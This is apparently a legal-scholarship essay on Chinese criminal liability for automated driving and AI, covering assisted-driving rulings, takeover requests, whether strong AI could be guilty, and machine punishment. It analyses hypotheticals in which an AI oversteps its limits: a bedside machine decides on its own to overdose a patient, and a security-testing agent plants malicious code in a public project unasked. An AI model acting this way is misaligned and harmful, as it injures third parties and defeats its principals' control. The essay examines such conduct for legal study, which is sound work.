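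Liu and Wei Chao would disagree about a passenger who owns the car and has already seen it run several temporary red lights. On Liu's reasoning, an owner who merely rides along would still not be liable. Wei Chao would convict, because someone who knows that the car may break the rules can no longer rely on the maker. Wei Chao's answer is better, and the same reasoning applies to an owner who ignores a warning to have the brakes repaired or switches on automated driving in thick fog against instructions.

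### The ignored takeover request

Liu leaves open a question about takeover requests, and the answer depends partly on how automated the car is. China's national standard grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the system only assists a human driver. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. Pi holds that the person in the driver's seat has no such duty at Level 4, and a Level 5 car may not have a driver's seat.

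Recent Chinese rulings concern Level 2. In September 2025, a drunk man in Hangzhou switched on his car's assisted driving, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. Huanqiu reported that the system normally prompted drivers to take hold of the wheel after two minutes, and slowed the car if they did not. The man had fitted a device that imitated hands on the wheel. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving. According to Huanqiu, the court reasoned that the human is always the driver at Levels 0 to 2.

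The Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case in February 2026. Wei Zhezhe, a *People's Daily* journalist, reported in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!* (2026) ("Assisted driving does not excuse the owner") that the person who activates the system still performs the driving task and must ensure safety. A Wuhan court reached the same result in 2026. Huanqiu reported that the driver had fallen asleep at a traffic light with more than 212 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood. The court sentenced him to one and a half months of detention and fined him 3,000 yuan.

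Nobody died in either case, and drunk driving is an intentional crime, so the rulings do not directly test Liu's rules on negligence. They do settle that the human driver owes the driver's duty of care at Level 2. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes drivers as retaining "full responsibility" for safe driving. The court was not asked whether the maker can also be negligent, so the rulings do not exclude that possibility.

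In October 2025, a car with assisted driving switched on hit a lorry in Jiangxi province, killing three people. According to Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Crash Kills Three* (2026), the driver had taken both hands off the wheel, and the official investigation blamed distracted driving and illegal parking. No Chinese court appears to have convicted a carmaker over such a crash.

Level 3 is more difficult because the car is driving when the takeover request comes. Pi compares taking over to grabbing the reins of a runaway carriage from a coachman who is about to faint. A person who tries and fails should not be guilty, and one who feels unable to take over should be allowed to wait until the car has stopped. Unless traffic law creates a duty to take over, Pi would not convict the person of the traffic-accident crime, though another negligent crime might apply. Pi concludes that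 Level 3 cars are suitable only for experiments and training algorithms.

Pi's reasoning protects a driver who gets two seconds' warning on a motorway, but it gives little help to one watching a film if the request to take over came in good time and the law required a response. Under the article on assisted driving, the test is whether the driver could reasonably rely on the system and whether failing to take over breached a duty. Huang considers a harder case, in which the alarm fails but the driver is asleep, despite clear instructions to touch the wheel every few seconds. Huang would still hold the maker liable, but would reduce its liability because the driver was careless. Liu would punish the maker and the driver separately, but doesn't say whether one's fault reduces the other's punishment.

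### What Liu asks of the legislature

Liu first asks the state to review developers' qualifications and the content of their research strictly, and to set national rules for making and testing self-driving cars. The government has since moved in this direction. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reported a draft of mandatory safety requirements in April. For driverless cars, Pi would add that an emergency program must never save the passengers by redirecting the danger towards bystanders. If every option would hurt someone outside, the car should brake in its own lane.

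Liu also asks for rules on who is liable for the harm. The draft traffic law had its first reading in August 2026, and MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the legislature was taking comments until 26 September. Under the draft, makers or importers would be responsible for traffic violations while automated driving was active, unless they proved that the function was unrelated to the violation. This is close to the legal duty that Liu's example needed. On its face, the rule would also cover the moments after a takeover request if the system was still driving.

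The draft rule would not by itself make anyone guilty of a negligent crime. The prosecution must prove guilt in a criminal trial, so it could not rely only on the maker's failure to disprove a violation. Another of the February guiding cases supports treating a violation and criminal guilt as separate questions. The Supreme People's Court said in that case that fleeing an accident does not make a driver criminally responsible for it if the flight neither caused nor worsened it. Judges must examine the causes themselves, even if the police report assigns the driver full responsibility.

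On data, Liu wants people to have a right to know and to consent, and wants holders to destroy information that can identify someone. Liu thinks data that cannot identify anyone should circulate freely, and so would separate the two kinds when they enter a system. But Liu later points out that generative AI can identify people from apparently harmless data, which weakens this proposal. Liu would also give special protection to records of a person's movements, but after a crash a court may need those records to find out whether the car or the driver was at fault. The draft traffic law would let the police retrieve a car's data after a crash, so any duty to destroy that data would have to leave them enough time to retrieve it.

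Liu says AI legislation should mainly encourage and guide, and only secondarily restrict. This is in tension with the heavier liability Liu wants for developers of weak AI. Wei Chao rejects the idea that fear of slowing innovation can excuse a maker who has committed a crime, since every industry could make the same argument. The better way to encourage developers is to tell them in advance what they must test and when they must stop a car.

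## When the machine itself would share the liability

Liu would shift liability away from humans only for strong AI. In the 2019 article, Liu holds a strong AI solely liable if it does serious harm by its own decision. If it acts together with a developer or user, Liu applies the rules on joint crime and holds them jointly liable.

Suppose a later version of the bedside medicine machine has a will of its own. It decides that the rich uncle is taking up a bed somebody else needs and gives him an overdose, although no human wanted him dead. Liu would convict only the machine. If the nephew had asked it to kill his uncle and it had agreed, both would be guilty of intentional homicide. If the machine were weak AI, only the nephew would be guilty, because a tool cannot agree to anything.

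Liu thinks it would be wrong to punish only the people behind a strong AI, since the AI would have escaped their technical control. One illustration is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which robots ordered to protect people reinterpret their orders and lock everyone indoors. A real example is Norman, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained in 2018 on images and descriptions of death. Liu accepts that Norman has no will, because its morbid descriptions still depend on the researchers' data and program.

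### Liu's case for a guilty machine

Liu first argues that strong AI would be able to recognise and control its own conduct, which is the capacity the law requires of people. It would perceive facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears", use the ethical and legal norms in its program to judge what its act meant, and decide for itself whether to go ahead. The argument follows almost directly from Liu's definition of strong AI. A court could use it to decide how to treat such a machine, but it is no reason to expect that one will exist.

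Liu Renwen replies that capacity is necessary for criminal liability but not sufficient, and quotes Pi Yong's example of animals, which can recognise things and control themselves but cannot be offenders. The example doesn't prove much, because a dog that bites someone does not understand what the bite means in law and so lacks capacity in Liu Xianquan's sense.

Liu Renwen is more persuasive in arguing that the capacity must be social, meaning that an offender must understand a rule and be able to choose not to break it. But Liu Xianquan could accept this, since strong AI is supposed to judge its conduct by legal and moral norms. The objection then rests on Liu Renwen's claim that only humans can be criminally liable, which is the point in dispute.

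Liu Xianquan also compares strong AI with organisations, which Chinese law already punishes. An organisation exists only through its members, while a strong AI would be an individual with its own will. Liu therefore sees no reason to punish organisations but exempt the machine, which is more like a person. In a 2019 reply to critics (*Faxue Pinglun*, no. 5), quoted by Liu Renwen, Liu Xianquan adds that organisations are not alive either, so life cannot be a condition of liability.

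The point about life is right, but the law punishes organisations because people run them, not because they resemble people. Ye Liangfang (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal liability?"), explains that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, who then have a reason to improve how it is managed. A strong AI has no such people making its decisions. Liu Renwen adds that other branches of law recognised companies before criminal law did, and that a company keeps the proceeds of its crimes, while a machine has no right to own anything.

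The foreign precedents are weaker still. Liu cites a 2016 European Parliament report proposing that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" and make good the damage they cause. This recommendation concerned compensation and did not address crime.

Liu Xianquan also cites Saudi Arabia, which gave citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017. Liu Yanhong calls this a publicity stunt by a country where women could not yet legally drive alone. She quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who thought that giving citizenship to a machine that only recognises patterns humiliated and misled humanity. Liu Xianquan concedes that Sophia and the robots in the European report were far from strong AI.

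### Punishing a machine

Some scholars object that China's existing punishments cannot apply to a machine, which has no life or liberty to lose and no property to confiscate. Liu replies that legislators first decide what counts as a crime and then how to punish it, as they did with organisations.

For a strong AI that exists only as software, Liu proposes deleting the data it needs to commit the crime, altering its program or deleting the program. Liu compares deleting the data to cutting off a murderer's hands, and deleting the program to execution. If the machine has a body, a court could confine it while people re-entered ethical and legal norms into it, and destroy it if reform was impossible. If the law ever let machines own property or hold political rights, a court could also fine them or take away those rights.

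The oddest of these punishments is altering the program. Liu would restrict the machine's learning until it lost its independent capacity and could act only under human control. The nearest human equivalent would be an operation to remove someone's free will. By Liu's own definitions, the altered machine would be weak AI, which cannot be liable for anything.

Liu Yanhong says that deleting a machine's data, replacing its program or scrapping it is just repair. Service centres do this every day, and the only justification they need is that it works. She argues that punishment should condemn and hurt the offender, but a machine feels less than an ant does. She thinks technical rules for developers and users could achieve the same results.

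Ye makes a related argument about deterrence. Drawing on Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, Ye reasons that punishment prevents crime because people expect more pain from it than pleasure from the crime, but a machine feels neither pain nor pleasure. Ye compares punishing a machine to the animal trials of medieval and early modern Europe, such as the prosecution of rats at Autun in 1522 for eating the barley crop. Those trials were pointless because the animals could not connect the trials with what they had done.

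Liu answers the point about feeling by predicting that machines may one day have emotions and a sense of touch, and that courts could then consider using human punishments on them. A better answer to Ye is that a threat can deter without causing pain if it endangers something the threatened party wants. A strong AI that wanted to finish a task might avoid crimes that would lead to its deletion, even if it felt nothing. This answer would not satisfy Liu Yanhong, who regards suffering as part of what punishment is.

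Liu Renwen objects that deleting a machine's memory of a crime may not stop it from committing another, and that if altering the program does work, the designers should have done it before anyone got hurt. Liu Renwen therefore proposes safety measures, which deal with future danger and do not require guilt. If there is evidence that a machine has seriously harmed people and will go on doing so, the authorities would consult technical experts and then remove the danger.

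This proposal is more useful because a court could apply it to machines that already exist. The court could have the bedside machine switched off without first deciding whether it had a will, but would still need to protect the owner. Liu Renwen cites Zhou Mingchuan's view that deleting a machine's data is really a restriction on its owner's property, and an innocent owner should at least get a hearing.

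Safety measures would be harder to defend if a machine really did have a will, because they would let the authorities destroy it without deciding whether it was guilty, whereas Liu Xianquan's scheme would at least give it a trial.

### Can a machine have a will?

Ye accuses other sceptics of wavering, because they deny that present machines can be liable but don't rule it out for future ones. Ye denies that strong AI will ever exist. Part of the argument, made in 2019, was that machines had high ability only in single fields and had no way to learn anything truly new. That part looks much weaker now that general-purpose models work across many fields and prove new theorems.

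Ye thinks that consciousness develops as a person grows up among other people, and that a machine cannot develop this way however skilled it becomes. Scientists do not know how the brain produces consciousness, and Ye holds that even if they found out, they could not put it into a machine. But while they don't know, it is hard to be sure that only brains can produce it.

Ye also finds it contradictory to say that a machine has free will and that people could always turn it off, but this is a mistake, because a prisoner locked in a cell still has free will.

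Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定* ("The negation of AI's 'subjectivity' in criminal law"), argues that criminal lawyers will make no progress on whether AI can be a subject of liability if they look only to their own theory. Zhen turns to cognitive science and concludes that AI cannot be one, because it only simulates the lower levels of human cognition. Zhen is right about the method, whether or not the conclusion lasts, because Liu's scheme makes liability depend on a fact about minds that legal argument cannot establish.

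The German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf would avoid the problem by extending concepts such as action and guilt to machines where this is useful, since he thinks even human free will is a fiction that the state needs. Jan Joerden, who devised the case of the navigation device in the fog, objects that guilt means nothing without freedom. Liu agrees with Joerden that freedom is essential and with Hilgendorf that a machine could be guilty. His position is the hardest of the three to apply, because someone has to show that the machine is free.

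### Legislating in advance

Liu wants to legislate before strong AI exists because technology moves quickly and criminal law takes a long time to write. If lawmakers wait, people may no longer be able to control the machines. Liu relies on Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end human civilisation, and sees no reason to doubt a famous physicist on a question of science. Because business leaders want to avoid regulation, Liu gives less weight to Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, who said that AI could not threaten human safety.

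Hawking was not an AI researcher, and Liu admits that some scientists disagreed with him. Liu still argues that lawyers should prepare for strong AI as a precaution. If it never comes, they will only have worried for nothing, but if they dismiss it and it does come, they will have no time to respond.

Liu Yanhong counts the criminal liability of machines among the problems she calls false. She thinks that provisions nobody can use waste resources, and asks whether lawyers should also write laws for aliens and Iron Man. She adds that a machine cleverer than people might not accept the punishments they had prepared for it, and might be considering how to legislate for humans. Liu Renwen also denies that machines can be offenders, but thinks she goes too far in dismissing the subject. Machines have already killed people, and Liu Renwen doubts that existing doctrine can deal with highly autonomous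 ones.

The comparison with aliens is unfair, because no company is trying to build an alien. But Liu's caution supports a different law from the one Liu proposes. If the danger is that people will lose control of machines, the power to delete a guilty machine helps only while people can still delete it. Rules that make developers test and contain their systems would apply earlier. Liu also wants rules for developers, and these don't require treating the machine as an offender.

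### Would a liable machine shield its developer?

Liu wants developers of weak AI to bear heavier liability, but that liability might disappear if a strong AI acted alone. A company prosecuted over a death would so have a reason to argue that its product had a will of its own. A presumption that any learning system is weak AI would limit this defence, but the company could still try to rebut the presumption.

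Liu does not say what happens to a developer who was at fault when a strong AI decided to kill. A developer who knew that the bedside machine was likely to kill patients, and accepted this, would have acted with intent. A merely careless developer could not be the machine's partner in a joint crime.

In the case of the restart error, Liu held the careless developer negligent even though the nephew acted with intent. This suggests that a developer who failed to test a strong AI properly should also remain liable for negligence, even though the machine acted deliberately. The machine would be liable alone only if the developer had done nothing wrong. Such a developer doesn't need the machine's liability for protection, since nobody would be guilty if a weak AI had caused the same unforeseeable death.

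The user may also remain at fault. Liu Renwen imagines a surgical robot that makes an error during a hip replacement. The doctor who should be supervising fails to step in, and the patient needs a second operation. Liu Renwen holds the doctor negligent. It would be strange to excuse the doctor because the robot had a will, since that would be a reason to watch it more closely.

Liu Renwen accepts that there is a gap in responsibility when developers have met every reasonable standard and could not have foreseen what the machine did. Convicting the machine would fill this gap only in name. The machine could not compensate the victim unless the law gave it property, and Liu Yanhong points out that the money for any insurance or compensation fund would come from people.

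Yu Chong (2019), in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Evaluating AI in criminal law from the perspective of compliance"), offers developers a different kind of protection. Yu thinks the law should judge how people developed and used the AI, and that the debate about guilty machines distracts from data and algorithms. Under Yu's proposal, a company would analyse its risks, appoint independent compliance staff and check its training data and algorithms. If it really did this, a court could reduce its punishment or even find no crime. A company that knew about unlawful conduct and could have prevented it might still be guilty for doing nothing.

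This is a better incentive than a defence based on the machine's will, because the company earns protection by taking care. But Yu also says compliance programmes do not cover what nobody can control. A court would have to make sure a company did not benefit from making its system uncontrollable.

### ChatGPT and AI agents

Liu treats ChatGPT as weak AI, so no liability passes to it in its current form. But in a 2024 article in *Faxue Luntan*, Liu writes that generative AI may change how the law divides and transfers liability, and even who can bear it. Liu argues that nobody can rule this out merely because such systems are not human, are not alive, have no human brain or cannot serve existing sentences.

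Liu then argues, in terms that recall Immanuel Kant, that generative AI may be subject, as people are, both to the laws of nature and to a moral law that it gives itself. Liu presumes from this that it may have free will. This is too hasty, because removing four reasons against liability does not supply a reason for it, and a criminal court cannot convict on the basis that the accused may have free will. The argument also fits badly with calling ChatGPT weak AI.

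Most scholars are more cautious. Zhang Liqing (2021), in *人工知能時代における刑法への挑戦と対応* ("Challenges to criminal law in the age of AI, and responses"), holds that a self-driving car has no legal personality and that its conduct has no meaning in criminal law. Maimaiti Wusiman (2024), in *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能的刑法规制* ("Criminal law regulation of generative AI such as ChatGPT"), observes that criminal lawyers in China mostly treat ChatGPT as a tool, but thinks this view is outdated because such systems will inevitably become more than tools.

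AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the boundary harder to apply. In a hypothetical case that Liu has not discussed, a company asks an agent to test the security of the company's network. The agent plants malicious code in a public software project that the company uses, although nobody suggested this.

The agent acted autonomously in the ordinary sense, but Liu's test requires consciousness and will. Liu also describes a guilty machine as acting outside the program that people designed. This description makes sense for a machine whose program lists what it may do, but an agent runs on a trained network with no such list. If "outside the program" means outside what people wanted, the agent qualifies, but so does any device that malfunctions. If it means that the program did not determine the act, it is hard to see how any software could qualify.

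Asking the agent whether planting the code was wrong would not settle the matter. It might well say yes, which looks like the recognition Liu describes, since the agent can apply moral and legal norms to the act. But it could have learned that answer from human writing, and the answer does not show that it considered the norm when it acted. The agent was also pursuing a goal the company had set, so its conduct looks more like a bad choice of means than an act of its own will.

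Under Liu's scheme, the agent would therefore count as weak AI, and a court would have to consider whether the company or the developer was liable. The company may have given the agent internet access that the task did not require, or the developer may have known that it had attacked outsiders before. But the Chinese offence of damaging computer systems requires intent, so if both were only careless, there might be nobody to convict. The legislature could create a negligence offence for people who develop or run such agents, without having to decide whether an agent has a will.
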